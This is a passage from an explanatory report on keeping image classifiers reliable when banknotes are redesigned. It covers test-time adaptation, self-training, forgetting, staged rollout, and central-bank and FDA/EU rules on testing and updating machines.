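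Their remedy needs a small labelled sample of the new data. An algorithm divides this sample into familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The familiar ones determine the weights $w$ for the old data, and the unfamiliar ones join the training directly:

$$(1-\alpha)\,E_{\text{old}}[w\,\ell] + \alpha\,E_{\text{unfamiliar}}[\ell]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs. In one test, the training digits were all red and the new ones were red, green or blue. With only two labelled new examples per digit, the method generally did better than ordinary weighting, and only its network learned to use all three colours.

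Anyone can see which banknotes have the new design, so a developer does not need an algorithm to pick out the unfamiliar inputs. The developer only has to label some new notes and add them to the old data.

### Adapting the model while it runs

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use, without any labels. A well-known method, Tent, tries to make the model more certain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities,

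$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. After each batch of inputs, Tent lowers the average entropy by adjusting the normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside the network. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that such methods assume confident answers are usually correct.

The blue 10 violates this assumption. Its scores of (2, 3, 9, 1) give an entropy of about 0.028. Raising the score for "20" from 9 to 10 cuts the entropy to 0.012 and raises the model's confidence in this wrong answer from 99.6% to 99.9%.

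*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) examined 168 questions that a multimodal model answered correctly until researchers corrupted the images. The model then ranked a wrong option above the right one, by an average margin of 0.258. Making the model more confident in its answers would have reinforced these errors.

Entropy cannot be used to identify the best of several adapted models. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one method five times on badly blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropies ranged only from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate. Combining several differently adapted models made the results more stable.

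Adaptation helps when the whole image changes but its content does not. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested it on 75 versions of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, made by applying 15 distortions at five strengths each. At the greatest strength, the adaptation method Tent raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. Across all strengths, it raised accuracy by 28 percentage points on noisy images, 15 on blurred ones and 5 on those with simulated weather. Tent and two related methods each lowered accuracy on six or seven of the 75 versions. The images in these versions were only mildly changed, such as being slightly brighter, and the original model was already at least 90% accurate on them.

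Most of the gain came from updating the averages that the normalisation layers use, not from lowering the entropy. One of the related methods only recalculates these averages from the new images, and it gained 12.2 points on average, compared with 13.3 for Tent. Recalculating the averages could help a banknote recogniser with a dirty lens or a new camera, which alters every image in a similar way. It would do little for a redesign in its first weeks, because when 2% of the notes are new, the averages hardly change.

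When a new denomination is introduced, adaptation can make a model more confident in assigning the unknown notes to known classes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) address this by sorting inputs into known and unknown classes, then lowering the entropy of the model's predictions for the known ones and raising it for the rest. On a score that combines recognising known classes and detecting unknown ones, their method beat the best alternatives by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The sorting depends on how closely an input's features match a known class and how uncertain the model is, so a new note that closely resembles an old one could still be sorted as known.

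### Training on the model's own answers

In self-training, the model trains on its own labels for new images. Here it would label every blue 10 as a 20, and those labels would pass a confidence threshold of 0.99, so training on them would strengthen the error. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a loop in which confidence in the wrong labels rises, more of them pass the threshold, and nothing outside the model corrects them. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (2021) found that under distribution shift, a model's own labels also lean towards a few classes, and the correct ones become harder to identify.

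Self-training can work when the input changes gradually, however. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) tested this on photographs of American high school students labelled as male or female. A model trained on pictures from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on others from those years but only 75% accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later pictures raised this to 77%. Self-training instead on 14,000 unlabelled pictures from the years between, a few at a time, raised it to 84%. At each step, the pictures had changed so little that the model labelled most of them correctly.

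Kumar and colleagues also tried a transition in which only the share of pictures from the later period grew. Self-training in steps did not help, because each later picture was as unfamiliar as before. A banknote launch is a change of this kind. Wear is more like the changing portraits, since it alters each note little by little. Even with gradual change, errors can build up, and in one example the researchers give, they grow exponentially with the number of steps.

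A model's own labels may add little even when they are correct. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) used a model's labels for photographs of the sky when their confidence reached 0.95. These labels were highly accurate, but the improvement was small because most were for images the model already classified confidently, and clear skies were over-represented.

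*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) presents a method that keeps automatic labels only where it can hold their error rate to a chosen limit. The error rate stayed close to that limit when the researchers changed the brightness of the photographs. But the guarantee doesn't cover distribution shift, and a change in brightness is much milder than a banknote redesign.

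### Images of the new note

The labels for a new design therefore have to come from outside the model. This is easy with sample notes from the central bank, because the developer knows what each note is worth before recording it.

A phone-app developer without samples can make synthetic images from the published design by turning, blurring and darkening it, covering part of it and placing it on different backgrounds. Many developers already alter real photographs in similar ways during training. Oviedo and colleagues randomly rotated and cropped their banknote images and shifted the colours, while Ali rotated, enlarged and moved images. Shifting the colours may be particularly useful before a redesign because it makes the network less likely to rely on one exact shade.

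If every image of the new 10 is synthetic and every image of the old notes is a real photograph, the network can also learn that artificial-looking images are 10s, much as the roadside detector learned the texture in a game engine. The developer can reduce this risk by making synthetic images of the old notes in the same way. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* adds that methods that do well on shifts from synthetic to real images often fail on shifts between two real settings, where the mix of objects and the layout change as well as the appearance. A developer can check how well synthetic images work by training on the published picture of an earlier redesign and testing on real photographs of it.

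The law may limit what developers can copy or share. England and Japan, among others, regulate the reproduction of high-resolution banknote images. Oviedo and colleagues therefore published embeddings instead of their photographs. To make each embedding, they shrank a photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and used a network to turn it into a list of 256 numbers that describes it. They argue that nobody could feasibly reconstruct a high-resolution note from these numbers.

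### Wrong and planted labels

The volunteers and paid workers who photographed notes for BankNote-Net put the images of each side of each note in a separate folder. A photograph in the wrong folder gets the wrong label, and the researchers checked the collection by hand for such mistakes. Checking 500 images of a new note at ten seconds each takes less than an hour and a half.

Random mistakes in a small share of the labels may do limited damage. Fang and colleagues randomly changed 20% or 40% of the training labels to other classes. With the help of a small labelled sample of new data, their method still did better than the alternatives. Planted labels are more dangerous because they can all push the model towards the same wrong answer.

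Outsiders could plant false labels if an app learned from its users' corrections, or if a cash machine treated every note it accepted as a correct example. A counterfeiter whose notes passed the checks would then help train the machine to accept more of them. To prevent this, the owner can record where each image came from, limit the share of a class's images that any one source supplies, and, for a new design, use only labels from sample notes or trained staff.

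### One class for both versions, or two

If the classifier has one class per denomination, the developer can add images of the new 20 to the existing class "20" without changing the software that uses the classifier's output. Training on both versions under one label also favors features they share, such as the numeral, which may help the network read the next redesign. However, the class must now cover two quite different appearances, and the output no longer shows which version the machine has received.

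A validator usually has to identify a note's version, because the authenticity checks differ. Schulte and colleagues and Oviedo and colleagues both used separate classes for the old and new versions. Separate classes also let the operator see how quickly the new notes are spreading, and drop the old version from the list of valid notes when the central bank withdraws it.

Separate classes for the old and new designs can cause unnecessary refusals. Suppose a fold hides most of a note, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.600 to "old 20" and 0.395 to "new 20". A system that requires at least 0.99 for a single class refuses the note, although the combined probability that it is worth 20 is 0.995. A phone app can avoid this by adding the probabilities of all versions of a denomination before applying the threshold. A validator may still have to refuse the note if it cannot determine which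 authenticity checks to run.

*Nepali Banknote Models*, a collection of models for recognising Nepalese notes, divides the task further. Separate models check whether the image shows a banknote, then identify its denomination (from 11), the central bank governor's signature (from 20) and the year. The system then searches a database of stored embeddings for the closest match. In principle, a developer could add a new version of a note to the database without retraining the denomination model, provided this model already classifies the new design correctly.

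### Learning a note from a few photographs

At launch, a developer may have only a handful of images of a new note. BankNote-Net offers the most relevant evidence on how useful so few images can be. For each of its 17 currencies, Oviedo and colleagues trained a network on the other 16, pulling the embeddings of images in the same class together and pushing those of different classes apart. They then froze the network and trained a small classifier on top of it to recognise the omitted currency.

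The researchers trained the classifier on either 80% or 10% of that currency's images (10% was 5 to 20 images per class) and tested it on the rest. They compared the banknote network with one trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and one that started from random values. They averaged each result over five random seeds.

Oviedo and colleagues present the results as a chart without exact figures. The network trained on other currencies had higher accuracy than both alternatives and missed fewer notes of each class, and its results varied less between currencies. Its advantage was notable with 5 to 20 images per class. Its precision was about the same as the ImageNet network's.

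This suggests that a developer who already has a good banknote network could make a first working version for a new series from about a dozen photographs of each side of each note. Oviedo and colleagues mention new versions of notes as a possible use but did not test it. A new series is also harder. The small classifier only had to tell apart the notes of one unfamiliar currency, but after a redesign it must also distinguish the new 10 from the old 20, using features learned when blue notes were always 20s.

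The test images were probably also easier than those from real users. Because so few people photographed each currency and the photographs were split at random, the training and test images often shared a phone and perhaps a background. A high score on such images doesn't show how well the classifier would work for thousands of users with different phones. The experiment also didn't test validators, which use other sensors.

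### How much of the network to retrain

Training a small classifier on frozen features is quick and needs few images, but it cannot recover a numeral that the earlier layers have discarded.

Ali compared freezing a network's existing features with retraining every layer, using Ethiopia's notes, most of which had new designs from 2020. The network had learned those features from everyday photographs. With them frozen, it reached only 30% accuracy. Full retraining on the same banknote images raised accuracy to 98.9%.

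Frozen features from everyday photographs can work much better than this. Schulte and colleagues got excellent results on euro notes by retraining only the last layer, but they had far more images than Ali, all from similar cameras. Ali also used a very low learning rate in both experiments, which suits small adjustments to a trained network but may be too slow for new layers that start from random values, so the 30% may partly reflect too little training.

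It is sensible to retrain the last layer first and check the errors. If the model still confuses the new note with an old one of the same colour, the developer can then retrain the earlier layers with a low learning rate. This may allow the network to learn the missing feature, but it also risks degrading everything the network has already learned.

### Keeping the old notes readable

A network that trains only on new examples may lose its ability to handle the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In the invented currency, suppose that the numeral "20" adds 1 to the score for "10" and 3 to the score for "20", while blue at first adds 0 and 8. The developer then trains the model on new blue 10s alone. The easiest way to fit them is to make blue count for "10", so that blue now adds 8 to the score for "10" and 1 to the score for "20".

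| Training data | New blue 10: scores for "10" and "20" | Old blue 20: scores for "10" and "20" |
|---|---|---|
| Old notes only | 3 and 9 (wrong) | 1 and 11 (right) |
| Then new 10s only | 11 and 2 (right) | 9 and 4 (wrong) |
| Old and new notes together | 13 and 5 (right) | 5 and 13 (right) |

After training on the new 10s alone, the model classifies old 20s as 10s with about 99% confidence. Freezing the earlier layers would not prevent this, because only the last layer changes. When the training data includes both new 10s and old 20s, colour no longer separates them, so the model has to give the numeral more weight. In the last row, each numeral adds 9 to its own score and 1 to the other, and blue adds 4 to both.

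The standard way to keep a model from forgetting old inputs is to mix stored old examples into the new training data, which is often called replay. Dasari's experiments illustrate the danger of training only on recent data. Scheduled retraining did worst of the three retraining policies when old and new conditions alternated. On real loan records, models that learned continuously were 71.5% accurate without full retraining and 70.2% accurate with scheduled retraining. Dasari attributes the small drop to retraining on a short recent period, which briefly discarded earlier learning.

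The developer also has to choose the proportions of old and new images. If 500 images of a new note join 400,000 old ones, a random batch of 300 will on average contain fewer than one new image, and the network may learn the new note very slowly. The developer could instead put 30 new images in every batch. Over 10,000 batches, each new image would then appear 600 times, and the network might memorise its particular creases and background. Randomly altering the images reduces this problem, and using more varied images reduces it further.

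Some methods preserve what a model has learned without needing the old images. Guha Majumdar and Saha describe EATA, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the original data, and CoTTA, which repeatedly resets a random selection of parameters to their original values. Such protection can also limit how much the model learns. In their test, EATA, which also excludes uncertain images, differed by an average of only 0.09 percentage points from the method that only recalculated averages, and a new banknote requires a larger change than that.

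A developer who cannot keep the old photographs, for legal reasons or lack of space, may be able to keep their embeddings. At 256 numbers per image, embeddings for 400,000 old notes would take up about 400 megabytes. The developer can retrain the last layer on a mix of these and embeddings of the new notes. If the earlier layers change, however, the stored embeddings no longer match what the network produces, and the developer needs the original images or new photographs of old notes.

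## Testing the updated model and releasing it to every machine

A retrained classifier that reads the new note may be worse than the old version at other tasks, so the developer has to test it on much more than the new design. The owner has to make sure that every machine receives the update. Central banks have also set up their own tests for cash machines.

### What an update has to show

The updated model should give the right value for nearly every note of the new design, in every orientation and condition. If a model makes no errors on $n$ images, its true error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To show that the model misreads fewer than one new note in 1,000, the developer needs to test it on about 3,000 images with no errors. The images should come from many different notes, because 3,000 photographs of ten notes are much weaker evidence.

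The developer should also measure accuracy on each old design separately, because an average can hide a drop on a rare note. A tenth of the rarest euro class is just 29 images, so a perfect result on them rules out only error rates above about 10%.

The updated model needs a fresh test on objects that are not notes, even if the old model refused them all. A receipt or a foreign note might resemble the new class, and retraining can also change the model's confidence in the other classes. The test set should include mechanical accidents such as two overlapping notes and jammed notes, which Schulte and colleagues list among the typical inputs that a machine should return.

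A fourth test counts the inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which researchers call negative flips. Suppose the old model misread 50 of 10,000 old notes and the new one misreads 40. The new model may have corrected 35 of the old errors and made 25 new ones. Accuracy has risen from 99.5% to 99.6%, but 25 notes that used to work no longer do. If most of them are fifties with the same corner folded, some customers will find the machine worse after the update. The improvement could also be due to chance, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

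The euro study by Schulte and colleagues tested accuracy only on notes that the machines' existing software had recognised correctly, so every error was a negative flip. The fully trained network made none. When trained on only 50 images per class for 1,000 rounds, it misread between 0.13% and 0.23% of the notes, depending on the image format. A developer who retrains quickly on a few images should expect some negative flips.

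An updated model can also be too slow to use. The network in that study took about 20 milliseconds to compute the features of one image on a graphics card that cost €759. A sorting machine that handles 40 notes a second has 25 milliseconds to process each note, including the authenticity checks.

Finally, the developer should feed real notes through a real machine, to catch faults like the one with the clear strip in Australia.

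### Running the new model beside the old one

In a trial run, often called shadow mode, the machine runs both models on each image but acts only on the old model's answer, so a mistake by the new model harms no one. The London team discovered a mammography system's excessive recall rate by running it this way alongside normal screening.

Staff should check the notes on which the old and updated models disagree. If a network takes 100,000 notes a day and the models disagree on 0.2% of them, staff can check the 200 images in about half an hour, at ten seconds each. They should also check a small random sample, because the models will not disagree on notes that they both misread in the same way.

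A trial run before a new note's launch can show only whether the updated model performs worse on old notes, since no customer has a new one yet. The trial is still worth doing because old notes make up nearly all of the traffic in the first weeks after launch. If the machines are too slow to run two models, the owner can store the images and run the new model on them elsewhere.

### Releasing in stages

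The owner can then install the update on a few machines and wait before installing it on the rest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 machines receive it, each takes 100 notes a day, and the normal refusal rate is 0.5%. These ten machines would normally refuse about five notes a day in total. If a fault in the update raises the rate to 2%, they will refuse about 20. If the owner stops the release when the ten machines refuse 13 or more notes on the first day, there is a 96% chance of catching this fault that day, and a good update would be stopped about once in 500 times.

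Wrong values take longer to find. If the update misreads one note in 1,000, the ten machines make one error a day, and staff may not notice until they count the cash. The first stage should therefore last at least until staff have compared each machine's cash with its records.

The owner should compare the updated machines with similar ones that still have the old version, over the same days. A comparison with the previous month would mix the effect of the update with that of the new notes. The first machines updated should include every hardware model in the network.

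All this takes weeks, which an owner does not have if the software arrives as late as it did at Deutsche Bahn in 2013. The ECB's *Decision of the European Central Bank of 16 September 2010* (2010) also requires banks in the euro area to operate deposit-taking cash machines only with settings and updates that have passed a central bank's test. Banks can agree stricter settings with their national central bank, but cannot loosen the settings on their own to reduce complaints. An update therefore has to pass the test before even the first stage of its release.

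### The European Central Bank's test

The decision, which the European Central Bank (ECB) has since amended, sorts everything that a customer inserts into five categories. For machines that link each deposit to an account, they are:

| Category | What the machine finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not recognised as a euro note, for example because it is foreign or badly folded | Returns it |
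| 2 | The right image and size, but a security feature is missing or clearly wrong | Keeps it and gives no credit |
| 3 | The right image and size, but some features are unclear, usually because of wear | Keeps it and may give credit |
| 4a | Genuine and fit for use | Gives credit and may pay it out again |
| 4b | Genuine but too worn | Gives credit but does not pay it out again |

A national central bank tests the machine with a deck of genuine notes, counterfeits taken from circulation and imitations made for testing. It uses a separate set of worn and damaged notes to check whether the machine can recognise unfit ones. The figures in Schulte and colleagues' 2019 study still match the ECB's *Procedures for testing banknote handling machine types*, but two of them apply to fewer machines than the study suggests.

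| | As stated in 2019 | Current procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits accepted as genuine | None | None |
| Counterfeits withheld (category 2 or 3) | At least 90% | At least 90%, but only for customer-operated machines that link deposits to an account |
| Genuine notes refused or held as suspect | At most 1% of fit notes | At most 1%, but only for customer-operated machines |
| Genuine notes classed as fit | At least 90% | At least 90% |
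| Unfit notes classed as fit | At most 5% | At most 5% |
| Notes of a series or denomination that the machine does not support | Not mentioned | The machine must reject them all |

The last row matters most for a redesign. A machine without software for a new series passes only if it refuses every note of that series, so the test directly checks for silent failure. But testers can run this check only once they have the new notes. A pass remains valid for about a year, so a machine tested shortly before a launch could stay approved for months before a central bank tests it with the new notes.

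The published pass marks also depend only on how the machine categorises notes, not on whether it credits the right value. A machine that accepted a blue 10 as a genuine 20 would apparently still pass, although the authenticity checks for a 20 would probably reject the note first.

A machine can pass the test and still perform poorly in service. *Decision (EU) 2025/2182 of the European Central Bank of 16 October 2025* (2025) reports that in some countries, a high percentage of the notes that machines hold as suspected counterfeits turn out to be genuine. This can happen because counterfeits are rare. Suppose a million deposited notes include ten counterfeits, and a machine catches all ten but also withholds 0.1% of the genuine notes, well within the 1% limit. About 99% of the notes it withholds are genuine, and their owners have to wait for their money.

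Since that decision, national central banks may allow banks to run suspect notes through a second approved machine. This helps when the first machine had a dirty sensor, but it would not help with a redesigned note if both machines had the same outdated software.

### The list of approved machines and versions

The ECB publishes every type of machine that passes, together with its software version. Its *Successfully tested types of banknote handling machine* (2022), dated 25 November 2022, also gives the series and denominations each machine handles, the test date and the version of the test deck. Two cash machines made by NCR, the SelfServ 62 and 64, appear once with software version EU0118, which passed on 28 July 2022, and again with version EU0119, which passed on 21 September. An owner who knows only the model name cannot tell which version is installed.

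Many machines on the list have never been tested themselves, because the ECB also lists a model if its manufacturer guarantees in writing that it has the same hardware and software as a tested one. On the 2022 list, one test of Diebold Nixdorf's CINEO C2070 covered 26 other models. This is reasonable for the recognition software, but a fault in how one of those models transports a note could go unnoticed.

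An update that affects how a machine authenticates or sorts notes needs a new test. According to the ECB's web page *Successfully tested types of banknote handling machine*, a machine type also leaves the list if it fails a retest, its manufacturer refuses one, or 12 months pass without one. The ECB changes the counterfeits in the test deck about every two months, so a machine that passed last year may fail with the same software.

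### The Bank of England's framework

The Bank of England's test has the narrower aim of checking that machines do not give value for counterfeits, according to its *Framework for the Testing of Automatic Banknote Handling Machines* (2022). A machine must detect every counterfeit in the test pack in every orientation it accepts. Since January 2024, the pack that all machines must pass has included artificial counterfeits, which the Bank makes to simulate future threats. A test pack could also simulate redesigns by including mock notes of an invented series, all of which the machine should refuse.

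Under its framework, the Bank does not exhaustively test how machines perform on genuine notes, and it asks businesses to do this themselves. Its test uses five or ten notes of each denomination, all in good condition, and has no pass mark. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence, because a machine that refused 5% of new 20-pound notes, whichever way they entered, would still have a 60% chance of accepting all ten in a sample.

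Since February 2021, manufacturers have been able to run the tests on their own premises, according to the Bank of England's *Testing automatic banknote handling machines*. The Bank supplies the counterfeits, and a senior manager signs the results. Manufacturers that test this way don't have to try genuine notes, but they must certify that the machine accepts all current designs as advertised. The Bank can require a manufacturer to deliver a machine for an audit within six weeks, unless it is one of the largest sorting machines, which are too big to move.

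Self-certification lets a manufacturer test an update without waiting for a free day at the Bank, which helps when every manufacturer needs a test before the same launch. But it also means the test is run by the company with the most to gain from a pass. The bigger problem for a redesign is that a ticket machine could pass the counterfeit test while refusing every genuine new note, so its owner should try some in the machine before relying on the result.

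### Updates that never reach the machine

An approved update does nothing for a machine that still has the old software. Suppose 1,000 machines should have received one, but 60 did not, and customers insert 10,000 new notes:

| Installed version | Machines | New notes inserted | Refused or misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 940 | 9,400 | 9 |
| Old | 60 | 600 | 600 |

The new version of the classifier fails on just one note in 1,000, but the overall failure rate is 6.1% because 60 machines have not been updated. An owner who saw only the overall rate might blame the model and retrain it again. Sorting the failures by version shows that those 60 machines need the update instead.

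The owner needs a record of the version that each machine is actually running. A list of the machines that were sent the update is not enough, because a machine may download new software and never restart. Each machine should report its version regularly, and the owner should treat any machine that stops reporting as not updated. The record should also cover the confidence threshold and the table of valid notes, since a new model can perform badly with an old threshold. With such records, the operators of Ukraine's payment terminals could have said how many terminals still refused the 2,000-hryvnia note ten weeks after its launch.

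Central banks' rules make these records easier to keep. The ECB requires manuals to explain how users can check the software version. If a version on the Bank of England's list fails a retest, the manufacturer must give the corrected version a new number so owners can tell them apart. The Bank updates its list every month. Both central banks make users responsible for installing updates, and the ECB's decision rules out compensation for costs caused by new security features.

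Neither published list shows how many machines in service have the approved version. In the euro area, national central banks can inspect cash handlers' machines without notice. If they find a breach, they can set a deadline for correcting it and meanwhile bar the cash handler from recirculating the affected denominations.

### Planned updates to medical devices in the United States

Central banks look for new counterfeits themselves, add them to the test deck and warn manufacturers, rather than asking machine owners to test incoming notes for distribution shift. A medical regulator could hardly do the same for every hospital's scanners and patients, so it has to rely more on manufacturers.

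The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device that contains a learned model describe future updates in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan set out the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release the updates the plan covers without a new application for each one.

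For example, the maker of a mammography system could plan to set a new threshold whenever a scanner's software changes, and specify the test images and pass mark beforehand. Such a plan would suit the Grampian case, in which the scanner changed but the AI did not. An unforeseen change may still need a new application.

The FDA issued this guidance in final form in August 2025, but it is not binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* points out. A plan covers what happens after the maker decides to update, so it is of little use if nobody notices that an update is necessary.

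The FDA covers monitoring in a separate document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published as a draft in January 2025. The law firm Fenwick, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, describes monitoring plans that would track a model's performance and possible causes of a change, such as shifts in the input data. This is the most direct reference to detecting shift in any of these rules, but the draft is marked "Not for Implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA aims to finalise it during the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

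The agency is also starting to collect evidence from hospitals. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a healthcare-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. In November it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to decide how they would notice a failing device and who may switch it off. An owner of cash machines needs to make the same two decisions before a launch.

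### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. It does not prescribe a test for shift in the inputs, so a provider could in principle comply by measuring accuracy alone. Measuring accuracy requires correct answers and may reveal a problem late. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented it at the first one, much as under the FDA's plans.

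These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review lists credit assessment and recruitment as uses of stand-alone systems, and medical devices as an example of the regulated products. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write technical standards, which could include more detail on how to detect shift. The European Commission had also proposed replacing a uniform monitoring plan with more flexible guidance, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* by the law firm CMS.

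A banknote recogniser does not obviously belong to any of these high-risk groups. The central banks' tests cover machines that authenticate or sort notes, not phone apps that only announce a value. The developer of an app for blind people can therefore release an update for a new note without outside testing, even though blind users are the least able to notice a wrong answer.
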